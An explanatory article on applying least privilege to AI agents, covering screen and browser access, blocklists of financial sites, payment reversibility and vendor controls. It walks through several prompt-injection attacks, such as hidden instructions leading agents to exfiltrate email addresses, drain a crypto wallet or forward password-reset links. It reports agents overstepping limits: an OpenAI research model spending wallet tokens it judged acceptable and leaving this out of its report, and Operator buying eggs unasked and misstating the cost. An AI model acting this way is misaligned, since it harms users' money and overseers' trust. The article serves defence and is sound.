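# Least privilege for AI agents: limits on screen access, financial sites and moving money

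## What is least privilege, and why is it hard to apply to an AI agent?

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program or person should have only the access needed for the job. A clerk who prints invoices, for example, needs to be able to read the customer list but not delete it. Engineers have applied the principle for half a century, first to operating systems and databases and more recently to phone apps. They now have to apply it to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools, a web browser or a computer screen to carry out tasks for a user. An agent that books a train or files an expense claim often works inside the user's own accounts, where it can do almost anything the user can, including emptying a bank account. Developers, payment firms and banks try to limit this access by blocking financial sites, granting screen access one application at a time, making the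 agent stop before a payment, or capping what it can spend.

### The principles of 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the principle its classic wording: every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that programs eventually go wrong, and a program with fewer privileges can do less damage. Limiting privileges also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses one. The argument applies just as well to a program that makes mistakes or has been tricked as to a malicious one.

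The same part of the paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, contains seven other design principles, two of which come up often with agents.

Fail-safe defaults means that access is denied unless it has been explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this because the designers of a large system will give too little thought to some parts of it, and mistakes that deny access are easier to detect. If the designers list what is open and close everything else, which is now called an allowlist, a forgotten entry locks out someone who should have access, and that person soon complains. If they list only what is closed, which is now called a blocklist, a forgotten entry lets someone in, and nobody may notice. For example, a blocklist of banks leaves open any small credit union that its author never heard of.

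Complete mediation means checking every access to every object and being cautious about reusing the result of an earlier check. For example, a user who lets an agent into a mailbox has not settled whether it may forward a particular message ten minutes later. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore want each action an agent takes through a tool to be checked, instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start.

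### The confused deputy

A program can cause harm even when every permission check passes. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, tells a story he calls "nearly true" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a machine can run, and could name a file where it would write debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

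The customer had no right to touch the billing file, but the compiler did, and the customer could use the compiler's right just by supplying the file's name. Programmers still call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its own authority for them. Hardy explained that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its owner and its caller, and had no way to specify which authority to use for which file. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify one object and grant the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file without already holding that ticket.

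### How an agent works, and its three routes to a service

An agent runs in a loop, which OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* breaks into steps. The developer's software sends the task to the model, and the model returns one or more actions, such as a click or some typing. The software performs them and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model requests no more actions. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, uses the example of a user who wants a picture of a cat saved to the desktop. Partway through, Claude requests a left click at specific screen coordinates to open the web browser, and then a new screenshot. The model doesn't operate the computer directly, because other software carries out each request and can refuse it.

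An agent's authority depends heavily on how it reaches a service. A connector links it to one service, such as an email account, through a fixed set of operations, and an administrator can review these and remove some of them. In the browser, the agent uses web pages as the user would. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of its browser extension, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, describes Claude reading, typing and clicking "using your existing logins", so its authority covers every site where the user is signed in. Control of the whole screen, which developers call computer use, gives the agent screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Its authority then extends to every program on the machine, including the browser, unless rules for each application limit it. Anthropic calls this route "the broadest and slowest".

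*Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that Claude, in Anthropic's desktop assistant, tries the connector first, then the browser, then the screen. Anthropic justifies this order by speed and reliability, but it also happens to run from narrow authority to broad. Awkwardly, this means that a company that offers no connector gets visits from agents that have broad access to the user's browser.

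Connectors can also give an agent far more access than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant with a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. If the user signs in with an older type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, and they work in every project the user can open. The assistant needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise one project's open issues.

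### Trained limits and enforced limits

Developers worry most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page, email or file and the agent mistakes them for its user's wishes. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives the example of a harmless-looking to-do list with an invisible instruction to fetch the user's bank statements and share them in the document.

Developers can respond with a trained limit, a restriction that they teach the model or write into its instructions, and that the model may sometimes break. They can also build an enforced limit, which software outside the model applies whatever the model decides. Anthropic uses both. It trains Claude to avoid transferring funds and trading stocks, but warns users that these guardrails "aren't absolute" and are not a substitute for blocking sensitive apps. The app blocklist in the same product is an enforced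 limit. If Claude asks to use an app on the list, the software automatically denies the request.

OpenAI publishes an example of how tight an enforced limit can be. The model has to open the details of a parcel pickup on a test page. The software between the model and the browser allows only screenshots and left clicks inside the rectangle of one control. It checks the click's position again immediately before clicking, in case the page has moved since the approval, and it blocks the page's network requests. An attacker with full control of the model could only open the pickup details there. The limit can be this tight because the programmer knew in advance which click the task needed.

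A trained limit gives weaker assurance. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a gatekeeper that correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests still leaves 1 per cent for attackers to exploit. Attackers can also search for the wording that gets through. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) consider an agent whose only job is to summarise an email. If it also has tools for sending and deleting mail while it reads an attacker's message, safety depends on the model refusing to misuse them. Removing those tools for the duration of the task removes that dependence. They concede that this does not prevent misuse of a tool the task needs. An agent with a legitimate reason to make a payment can still send the wrong sum or pick the wrong recipient.

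### Why agents strain the principle

People were bad at applying least privilege long before AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub in which 99.8 per cent had more access than they needed. Most of the excess access persists because it goes unused. Agents don't seem to be better at limiting their access when they have the choice. In another study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 per cent of cases, although a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough.

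Least privilege is also hard to apply to agents because users state the task in ordinary language at the moment of use. The developer of a phone app knows beforehand what the app is for and picks its permissions from a standard list, and an analyst can compare those permissions with the code. With an agent, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, no developer has determined what the task requires, and there is no fixed program to inspect. They imagine a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, another code-hosting site, that the work is done. The right policy has three lines: the agent may open issue 745, it may write in the comment box, and it may touch nothing else on GitLab or in the browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change, and by now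 the agent's working memory contains text that strangers wrote. Wiping the memory is safe, but the agent then loses track of what it was doing.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines least privilege for agents as permissions that adjust as the task evolves and widen only with explicit authorisation. Researchers have built systems that try to work out these permissions from the user's words, but most users today get a standing set of permissions and some prompts to approve.

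Those standing permissions include the user's logged-in sessions. A browser can stay signed in to a site for weeks, and the site treats every request from that browser as the user's own. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning authority that comes with the environment rather than being granted for the task. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attack on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. The user asks the agent to investigate an issue on a public GitHub project, where anyone can post. An attacker's post directs it to Hacker News, a discussion site where the user is signed in, to copy the user's private email address and send it to a site the attacker controls. The user's task had nothing to do with Hacker News. As with Hardy's compiler, an outsider names the target and the deputy uses its own permissions to reach it.

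Rules for a browser agent are also hard to write because the agent acts by clicking, typing and scrolling. "Read my mail but delete nothing" is a clear instruction, but the same click can open a message or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. Meng and colleagues note that a rule allowing clicks only at one set of coordinates would make no sense, because those coordinates mean something different on another site or screen size.

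The hardest problem is probably that a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can fix that flaw at its source because a database can keep commands separate from stored text, but a language model has no such separation. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", thinks the flaw may never go away entirely, and advises developers to use ordinary, predictable software to limit what the system can do. By Anthropic's measurements, training has made recent models much harder to fool, but the company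 still tells developers that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands in a web page that conflict with the user's instructions.

David C also passes on a simple rule from an online exchange that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's material. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only a stranger's privileges. The rule is attractive, but applied strictly, it would stop an agent from paying an invoice it had just read.

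### Paying one electricity bill

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill and lets it work in the browser the user keeps open all day. The agent's developer has added no restrictions.

| | What the bill requires | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | The electricity company's billing site | Any site on the web, with the user already signed in to many of them |
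| Information | The amount due, the due date, the customer number | Email, bank balances and statements, medical records, work documents |
| Actions | Submit one payment form | Send messages, change passwords, place orders, add payees, sell shares |
| Money | The amount due, once, from one card or account | Whatever the saved cards and open bank sessions allow |
| Time | A few minutes | As long as the sessions last |

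Some items in the right-hand column have their own safeguards. For example, a bank may ask for a one-time code before it sends money to a new payee, which helps unless the agent can read the inbox that receives the code.

A careful user can remove much of the excess access without any new technology. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile that has no access to sensitive accounts, and OpenAI gives developers similar advice. If the profile is signed in only to the electricity company, an agent that follows a hidden instruction to fetch bank statements will reach only a login page. The profile does much less to reduce the excess in the rows on actions and money, because the agent could still pay twice, pay the wrong amount or switch on automatic payments on the billing site. And if the company accepts only bank transfers, the agent needs access to the user's bank to pay the bill.

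## Why are banking, investment and crypto singled out?

Developers are warier of letting agents use banking sites than shopping sites, mainly because a banking mistake can cost far more and is harder to undo. OpenAI described this reasoning early on, when it released its browser agent, Operator, in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (2025), which describes the agent's risks and safeguards, explains that OpenAI sorted tasks by how much harm they could do to the user or others, and how easily someone could reverse that harm.

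In OpenAI's example, an agent buying a pair of shoes searches for them, goes to the shop's checkout page and completes the purchase. Only the last step can do any harm, and the harm is mild, because the worst likely outcome is that the user is annoyed at getting the wrong shoes. OpenAI therefore allowed Operator to buy things but wanted it to ask the user before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It ruled out buying and selling stocks, which it considered too risky even with a confirmation. It also trained Operator to refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks, which the model did in 94 per cent of test cases. The agent that replaced Operator in July 2025 was similarly trained to refuse bank transfers, according to *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, an article from AARP, an American organisation for older people.

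Buying shoes and buying shares both involve spending money, so spending was not what set the restricted activities apart. The law also played some part. OpenAI's usage rules for Operator listed automated stock trading as a regulated activity, which users may carry out only if they comply with the relevant laws.

### Four causes of loss

OpenAI found it useful to ask whether the website, the model or the user might be working against the user's interests. A hostile website can carry a prompt injection, a model can make a mistake, and a user can ask for something harmful. Incidents since then suggest treating a model's mistakes, such as getting a sum wrong, separately from its spending money nobody told it to spend.

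In May 2026 an attacker emptied a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, puts the loss at 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker posted a coded message on X, the social network, and Grok and a trading agent called Bankrbot treated it as an instruction to pay. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker had also sent the wallet a digital collectible, and the collectible and the message together unlocked the agent's tools for making transfers. If so, a stranger could widen the agent's permissions by sending an item to the wallet. The founder of Bankr, which provided the wallet, said that nobody at xAI administered it and that Grok's X account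 controlled it entirely.

**The agent's own mistake.** Three months earlier, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away a fortune without anyone using a technical trick on it. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given it a wallet holding $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5 per cent of the supply. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent its entire holding of the new token, and later posted that it had meant to send $4. The story about the uncle may well have been invented, but it only persuaded the agent to make a small gift. The agent got the amount wrong by itself, probably because of a misplaced decimal point or a confusing interface.

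The size of the loss is uncertain. ForkLog values the tokens at about $250,000, while the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. Both figures come from multiplying a very large number of tokens by the price of a currency that was a few days old. The recipient sold part of the holding for about $40,000, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026), and the rest might have sold for far less than its quoted value.

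The best-known case of an agent exceeding its instructions dates from February 2025, when the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he describes logging it in to his grocery delivery services without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. While he was away from his computer, Operator bought a dozen eggs on Instacart without asking permission. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, service fees, a tip, a priority charge and a bag brought the total to $31.43, which Operator reported as $19.68. It had already found eggs for $5.99 on another site, although that site had a $20 minimum order. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

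A more troubling case involved almost no money. On June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and had to run it on a test network, where the tokens have little real value. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes what the model did when it couldn't get free test tokens. It wrote a program that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public. It found one with enough tokens and spent some of them on the network's fees. The model's logs show that it considered whether it had permission and decided that the public phrase and the tokens' low value made the spending acceptable. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found out only in an audit three months later. The company concluded that the model had acted on its own view of the harm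 instead of getting permission from the wallet's owner. This is worse than the missing confirmation in the case of Fowler's eggs, because the model considered the question of permission and answered it for itself, and the same reasoning could be applied to a wallet with real money in it.

Similar behaviour has reportedly occurred at real banks. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites unnamed sources at several banks who say that agents have acted independently of their users' instructions. Without names, amounts or logs, it is hard to tell how many of these cases were injections or plain mistakes.

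**A user may ask for something unwise or forbidden**, and the agent does exactly what it was told. For example, it might put the user's savings into a new cryptocurrency or order a regulated chemical. Pash's instruction to multiply $50,000 by twenty is arguably another example, although he may have meant it as an experiment. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026), a consumer finance article on trading agents, warns that users are responsible for the agents' mistakes.

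Real losses often have several causes. An Anthropic agent called Claudius lost more than $1,000 in three weeks while running a kiosk for The Wall Street Journal. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*, journalists talked Claudius into setting every price to zero, and it bought the PlayStation for "marketing purposes". Anthropic had a second AI agent supervising Claudius, but both agents accepted a forged board resolution.

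The cause of a loss matters because each restriction works well against some causes and badly against others.

| Cause | Asking the user first | Blocking financial sites | Capping the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Helps if the user sees the true recipient and reads the request | Stops payments on those sites, but not on a shop with a saved card | Limits the loss |
| Agent's mistake | Often the best remedy, since the user can spot a wrong item or amount | Prevents mistakes on those sites | Limits the loss |
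| Exceeding instructions | Fails if the agent decides when to ask | Works if software enforces it | Works unless the agent finds other money |
| Unwise or forbidden request | Little use, because the user will approve | Works if the user cannot lift the block | Limits the loss if someone other than the user sets the cap |

Training the model can help with all four causes. A trained model can also refuse a forbidden request that no general rule about websites would block, such as an order for an illegal product from an ordinary shop.

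### Which payments can be undone?

How much of a loss can be recovered depends heavily on how the money was moved. Protections differ between countries, and this comparison covers the United States.

Card payments are the easiest to undo. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tells consumers that credit and debit cards carry legal protections, and that credit card companies have a process for disputing a purchase and getting the money back. It is less clear that this process covers an agent's purchases. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from November 2026, compares the agent to a person who has borrowed the cardholder's card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the payment as authorised.

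Bank transfers are harder to recover. US law protects customers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts, but a customer who was tricked into authorising a payment cannot get a refund, according to Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers*. A payment made by an agent is hard to classify, because the customer authorised the agent but perhaps not the payment. Wire transfers, mostly used for large sums such as the price of a house, generally have weaker protections than other electronic transfers, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC).

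Instant payments also take away the customer's time to notice a mistake, because they settle in real time every day of the year (Boston Fed, *Instant Payments*). Payments through the two US instant systems, FedNow and Real-Time Payments, are final and irrevocable, according to Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account*. A sender who gives the wrong account number has no guarantee of getting the money back. This is a problem for agents that work from screenshots. OpenAI found that Operator tended to misread long, random-looking strings such as Bitcoin addresses, because it read them off the screen instead of copying and pasting them. The Federal Reserve's rule for FedNow allows banks extra time over a payment they suspect is fraudulent, according to PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud*. But an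 agent's payment may look ordinary to the bank if it comes from the customer's usual browser.

An investor generally can't cancel a completed securities trade just because an agent misunderstood the request. Exchanges can cancel trades at plainly erroneous prices, but that doesn't help someone who bought the wrong company's shares at the right price. The investor can usually sell the shares again, but loses any drop in price since the purchase, plus costs and perhaps some tax. The loss may be a few dollars or a large part of the investment. The money also stays in the investor's account, which makes a trade less useful to a thief than a transfer, although a thief can still profit by making other people's accounts buy an obscure share that the thief already owns. Selling a widely traded share looks easier to reverse than sending a wire, so OpenAI's stricter treatment of stocks probably has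 more to do with the size of the possible loss and with regulation.

Cryptocurrency transfers are the hardest to undo. The FTC warns that they usually have no legal protections, and that payers can normally recover their money only if the recipient returns it. In the Grok case, Bankr said that about 80 per cent of the funds had been returned and the rest was in dispute. In the Lobstar Wilde case, the recipient started selling the cryptocurrency instead.

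### Expected loss

A simple formula shows why developers restrict what an agent can reach even when they think that its model is good at resisting attacks:

**expected loss = attacks met × chance each succeeds × amount within reach**

Suppose a user's agent faces one attack a year, with a 1 per cent chance of success. If the agent can reach $20,000, the expected loss is $200 a year (1 × 0.01 × $20,000). If it can reach only $100, the expected loss is $1 a year. These numbers are illustrative, and real success rates vary widely between models and attackers.

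Each factor has its own remedy. Keeping the agent away from unfamiliar pages and strangers' messages reduces the number of attacks it meets. Better training reduces the chance that an attack succeeds. Permissions, if enforced, reduce the amount within reach, however good or poor the model is. To cut the expected loss from $200 to $1 through training alone, a developer would have to lower the success rate from 1 per cent to 0.005 per cent, then show that it stays there when attackers change their methods. Moving all but $100 out of the agent's reach achieves the same reduction in a few minutes.

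The $200 figure is an average of very uneven losses. Each user in the example has a 1 in 100 chance of losing $20,000 in a year. Among a million such users, about 10,000 would lose that sum each year, for a total of $200 million. With a $100 limit, the same 10,000 attacks would succeed, but the total would be $1 million and few of the victims would be in serious trouble.

The formula needs adjusting when an attacker can try repeatedly. If the attacks are independent and each has a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If nobody tops the account up after a theft, the expected loss is about $12,700 without the $100 limit and $63 with it. Multiplying the expected loss from one attack by 100 would give $20,000 without the limit, which is too high because a thief can empty the account only once.

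A fourth factor can account for reversibility, measured as the share of the money that the victim fails to recover. This share is close to zero after a successful card dispute and often close to one after a crypto transfer. If the disputed 20 per cent of Grok's tokens is never recovered, the final loss from the $150,000 theft is $30,000.

People can easily underestimate how much money an agent can reach. Fowler thought he was letting Operator look up prices, but he was also giving it access to his saved credit cards. Pash funded his agent with $50,000, and within days strangers had added tokens quoted at several times that amount. A limit on each transfer would still have applied as the balance grew, but his choice of how much to deposit didn't cap what the agent could send. Agents can also spend money without going through a payment page. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent belonging to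 the chief executive of Maxio, a software company, ran up about $1,000 in AI usage charges over one weekend, which blocking bank sites would not have prevented.

### The objection from email and health records

An agent can do as much harm in a mailbox or a medical account as in a bank. OpenAI's test results support this objection. Before adding safeguards, the company gave Operator's model 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, of which 8 were easy to fix within a few minutes and 5 were possibly severe or hard to reverse. In those 5, the model emailed the wrong person, removed labels from emails in bulk twice, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong food item for delivery. Only the food order cost money, and the medication reminder could have done the most damage.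 The sample is small and the model is now old, but nothing in the list suggests that serious mistakes are confined to payments. More recently, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported cases involving medical and government data as well as financial data.

A leak of medical records is also hard to reverse. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, and the bank or an insurer can refund one, but no one can make a diagnosis private again after a stranger has read it.

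An attacker can even use an agent's access to a mailbox to get into the victim's bank account. The attacker enters the victim's email address on the bank's website and requests a password reset. The bank emails a reset link, and the agent follows an instruction hidden in another message to forward the link to the attacker. Blocking the bank's site would not prevent this, because the agent never opens it. A one-time code sent to the victim's phone would stop the attack, unless the agent could read that too.

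OpenAI gave Operator a "watch mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites, including email services, when the user stops being active or leaves the page. The Washington Post reported that Operator required the same supervision on banks' sites. But OpenAI let Operator send an email once the user had confirmed it, and trained it to refuse banking transactions. Practical considerations explain this difference better than severity and reversibility alone. A thief can spend stolen money at once, while a stolen mailbox usually takes more work to turn into cash. A developer can cap a payment at $100, but has no similar way to cap the harm from an exposed medical record. Refusing to open email would make an agent useless for a large part of office work, while most people can do their own bank transfers without much trouble.

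These are decent reasons to start with finance, but serious harm can also happen outside it. A developer who restricts an agent's access to a bank should also restrict its access to the mailbox that receives the bank's reset links. A user can get similar protection by giving the bank an email address that the agent cannot open. Under the severity test, some financial tasks may also warrant looser limits. Paying an $80 electricity bill by card is much closer to buying shoes than to selling shares, and looking up a balance moves no money, although it exposes private information to the agent.

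## How does blocking a category of websites work, and what does it miss?

A category block stops an agent from opening any website in a given class, such as banking or cryptocurrency. It depends only on the site's address, which makes it easy to enforce but also causes many of its faults. For example, it treats checking a balance the same as emptying the account.

### From a web address to a decision

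Blocking a category of websites requires a list that assigns sites to categories. Suppose an agent follows a link to www.mybank.example/statements. The software that runs the agent looks up the site's name, www.mybank.example, in the list. If the name appears under "banking", the software applies the rule that the developer or an administrator has set for banking. The model isn't involved in this check, so an instruction hidden in a web page can't change the result.

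The simplest rule is to refuse access. The software can also ask the user for permission, or open the page with the agent's abilities switched off. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* describes an example of the last approach. If a user types the address of a blocked site into the browser built into Anthropic's desktop app, the page loads under a banner about the organisation's policy. The user can still use the page, but Claude's tools don't work there.

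OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, a guide for companies that use its Codex agent, tells administrators to write each rule for an origin, meaning the protocol, host name and port at the start of an address. https://shop.example and https://pay.shop.example are different origins, so a rule for the first doesn't cover the second unless the administrator writes a pattern that includes both. If two rules conflict, the blocking rule applies. Because an origin leaves out the rest of the address, these rules can't allow shop.example/help while blocking shop.example/checkout.

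Learning Claude's *Claude Security for Organizations*, an undated personal guide, reports that Anthropic's blocklist for organisations did not support wildcard patterns when its author tested it. Without them, blocking a bank that uses separate host names for logging in, cards and mortgages might take three entries, and an administrator could easily forget one.

UiPath, which sells automation software, includes ready-made website categories in its desktop agent, Delegate, so users don't have to enter every bank by hand. The categories are Banking, Payments, Crypto, Password Manager, Government and Healthcare. Clicking one adds a set of known sites to the blocked list. In UiPath's example, clicking Banking added 54 sites.

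### Where the check takes place

Developers and administrators can put the check in several places, and each has its own blind spots.

| Place | What the check can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Addresses that open in that browser | Other browsers and desktop programs |
| The browser itself | The same addresses, with more control over what parts of a page reach the model | Other browsers and desktop programs |
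| Office network | The site name requested by any program on the network | Usually the exact page, and whether a person or an agent is asking |
| AI provider's servers | The addresses, text and screenshots that the agent's software sends | Anything the software doesn't send |

To install Claude in Chrome, users must grant the webNavigation permission, which lets the extension intervene when it detects a high-risk website. This comes from a copy of Anthropic's help pages that the GitHub user thedavidyoungblood posted as *CLAUDE-in-CHROME_MONOfile_LLMs-txt_CopyPasta_DOCS.md*.

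A browser extension can't control programs outside its browser. When DefensX, a security vendor, helps companies block Claude, it covers browsers and applications without its extension by adding rules at the level of DNS, the system that turns a site's name into a network address. A company could use the same method to keep agents away from banks, but this would also lock out the accountant who runs payroll. Web traffic is encrypted, so a network filter also can't normally distinguish a bank's help page from its transfer form unless the company decrypts its employees' traffic.

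A check on the provider's servers is easy to update for every user at once. It works less well when the agent controls the whole screen, because a screenshot of a bank's desktop program may contain no web address to look up.

Administrators also have to know which routes to the web each list covers. According to Anthropic, one list of sites applies to both the Chrome extension and the desktop app's built-in browser. A separate setting limits network access from the sandbox, an isolated environment where Claude runs code. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide by a security vendor, warns that this setting doesn't apply to web search, web fetching or Claude in Chrome. An administrator who adds approved sites to it may wrongly believe that the browser is limited to those sites too.

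A rule may also fail. PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* (2026), another vendor's guide, reports that Anthropic's organisation blocklist "did not appear to restrict access" in testing. The guide gives no details of the test, and the cause may have been a temporary fault or a mistake in the settings. An administrator can check whether the blocklist works in a minute by asking Claude to open a blocked site.

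### How Anthropic's rule on financial sites changed

When Anthropic first released its Chrome extension to 1,000 testers in August 2025, it blocked Claude from sites with financial services, adult content and pirated content. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) says these blocks add to the permissions that users control and the confirmations before risky actions.

Anthropic no longer blocks financial sites. It now lists only adult sites and known pirated-content sites as off limits, and Claude asks for permission before opening a financial site.

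Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced the change, but probably made it between late December 2025 and early July 2026. The help pages that thedavidyoungblood copied mention the extension's release of 18 December 2025 and still list banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges as blocked. By July 2026, Travis Media's *Claude for Chrome* (2026), a programmer's blog post, described the current rule.

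The reason for the change is unclear. Anthropic's *Release notes* up to 1 September 2026 don't mention it. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, from 12 August, describes a new check that compares consequential actions with the user's original request, but doesn't mention financial sites. Neither does the announcement two weeks later that the extension was generally available. Anthropic may have decided that better training and the new check made the block unnecessary, or users may have complained about it.

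Anthropic's documentation on blocked sites is inconsistent. Its *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* page still lists banking, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the blocked categories that may stop a site from opening. This is probably out of date, since Harmonic Security reported in September 2026 that the default blocks had narrowed to two categories. A user whose agent can't open a bank's site would have trouble telling from these pages whether the cause was a rule or a fault.

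Anthropic has loosened a second default that affects banks. The browser in its desktop app starts without any of the user's logins, but the user can import cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's instructions, banking, email and single sign-on sites were unchecked by default. The current version, *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, describes every site as selected by default, with banking, email and sign-in sites labeled and listed first. A user who accepts the list without reading it may give Claude a working bank session. If the user signs in to a site in the built-in browser, Claude can also use that site in later sessions on the same computer.

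Anthropic still strongly advises against using either browser for financial accounts. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also lists purchases, financial transactions and trades as prohibited, whatever permissions the user has given. But the company no longer relies on keeping the agent off financial sites. Once the user agrees to let the agent onto one, protection depends on limits that apply after the page opens.

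### What other developers do at a bank's door

Google's agent in Chrome also asks the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, including banking and medical ones, according to a description of the design by Google's security team in December 2025. Ordinary software checks the address against a list of sensitive sites, so the model doesn't have to recognise that a site is a bank.

Google combines this with limits that change with each task. The browser keeps one set of sites that the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. A separate component decides whether a new site is relevant to the task, and Google shields it from web content so that a hostile page can't influence it. If a page contains a frame from a site outside these sets, the model doesn't receive the frame's contents.

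Letting an agent read a site but not act on it would, in principle, suit someone who wants help with a bank statement. The distinction is less useful if the agent has to click through several menus to reach the statement, because it then needs permission to act on the bank's site.

Under OpenAI's rules for companies, the administrator chooses which sites to allow by setting the default to Allow or Block and then adding exceptions. Each site can have its own rules for uploads, downloads and a more powerful kind of access meant for debugging. The administrator can also decide whether a user's approval lasts for one turn, which is the agent's work in response to a single message, or for the whole conversation. A company could let Codex open its bank's site, forbid uploads there and require a new approval after every message. Employees can't use an approval to override the company's restrictions.

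UiPath Delegate leaves more of the work to the person setting it up. Users can mark sites as trusted, which lets the agent act there without asking, or block them entirely. UiPath recommends blocking banking, payments and password managers. Delegate keeps separate lists for desktop applications, so blocking a bank's website doesn't also block the bank's desktop program.

### What the list misses

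Anthropic thinks it has probably missed some sites in its categories and asks users to report them. The United States alone has thousands of banks and credit unions, far more than the 54 sites in UiPath's example. A list of 54 could still cover most customers if it included the largest banks, but other customers would probably get no warning that their bank was missing.

New sites are a bigger problem, because they have no category until somebody classifies them. This particularly weakens the block against fraud. A criminal can set up a fake cryptocurrency exchange at an address that has never appeared on any list, so the agent may be able to open the fake exchange even though the block keeps it away from the real ones.

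Many payments don't involve visiting a financial site. A shop may embed a payment company's card form in its own checkout page, while the address bar still shows the shop's name. A filter that checks only the main address will classify the page as shopping. A stricter filter could also check the embedded form's address, but this would not help when the shop has already saved the customer's card. OpenAI's Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler's $31 eggs through a grocery delivery service, so a block on banks would not have stopped the purchase.

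A bank account may also be accessible through other applications on the computer when the bank's website is blocked, such as the bank's own program or accounting software that can send payments from the account. Harmonic Security points out that the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works with Edge, Brave and several other browsers, so a company policy that covers only Chrome doesn't restrict the extension in those browsers. An employee may also be able to use the same computer to switch to a personal Claude account, which the company's site rules don't cover. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can prevent this through their network settings, but those on its smaller Team plan can't.

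Some sites outside the banking category can also give an agent access to money. Harmonic Security advises companies to add password managers, payroll systems and the administration pages of sign-in services to their own blocklists, because Anthropic doesn't block them by default. A password manager may hold the company's bank login, and a payroll system can pay out the company's money.

### Naming the permitted sites instead

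An allowlist, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, blocks every site that isn't on it, including banks that a blocklist might miss and new scam sites that nobody has heard of.

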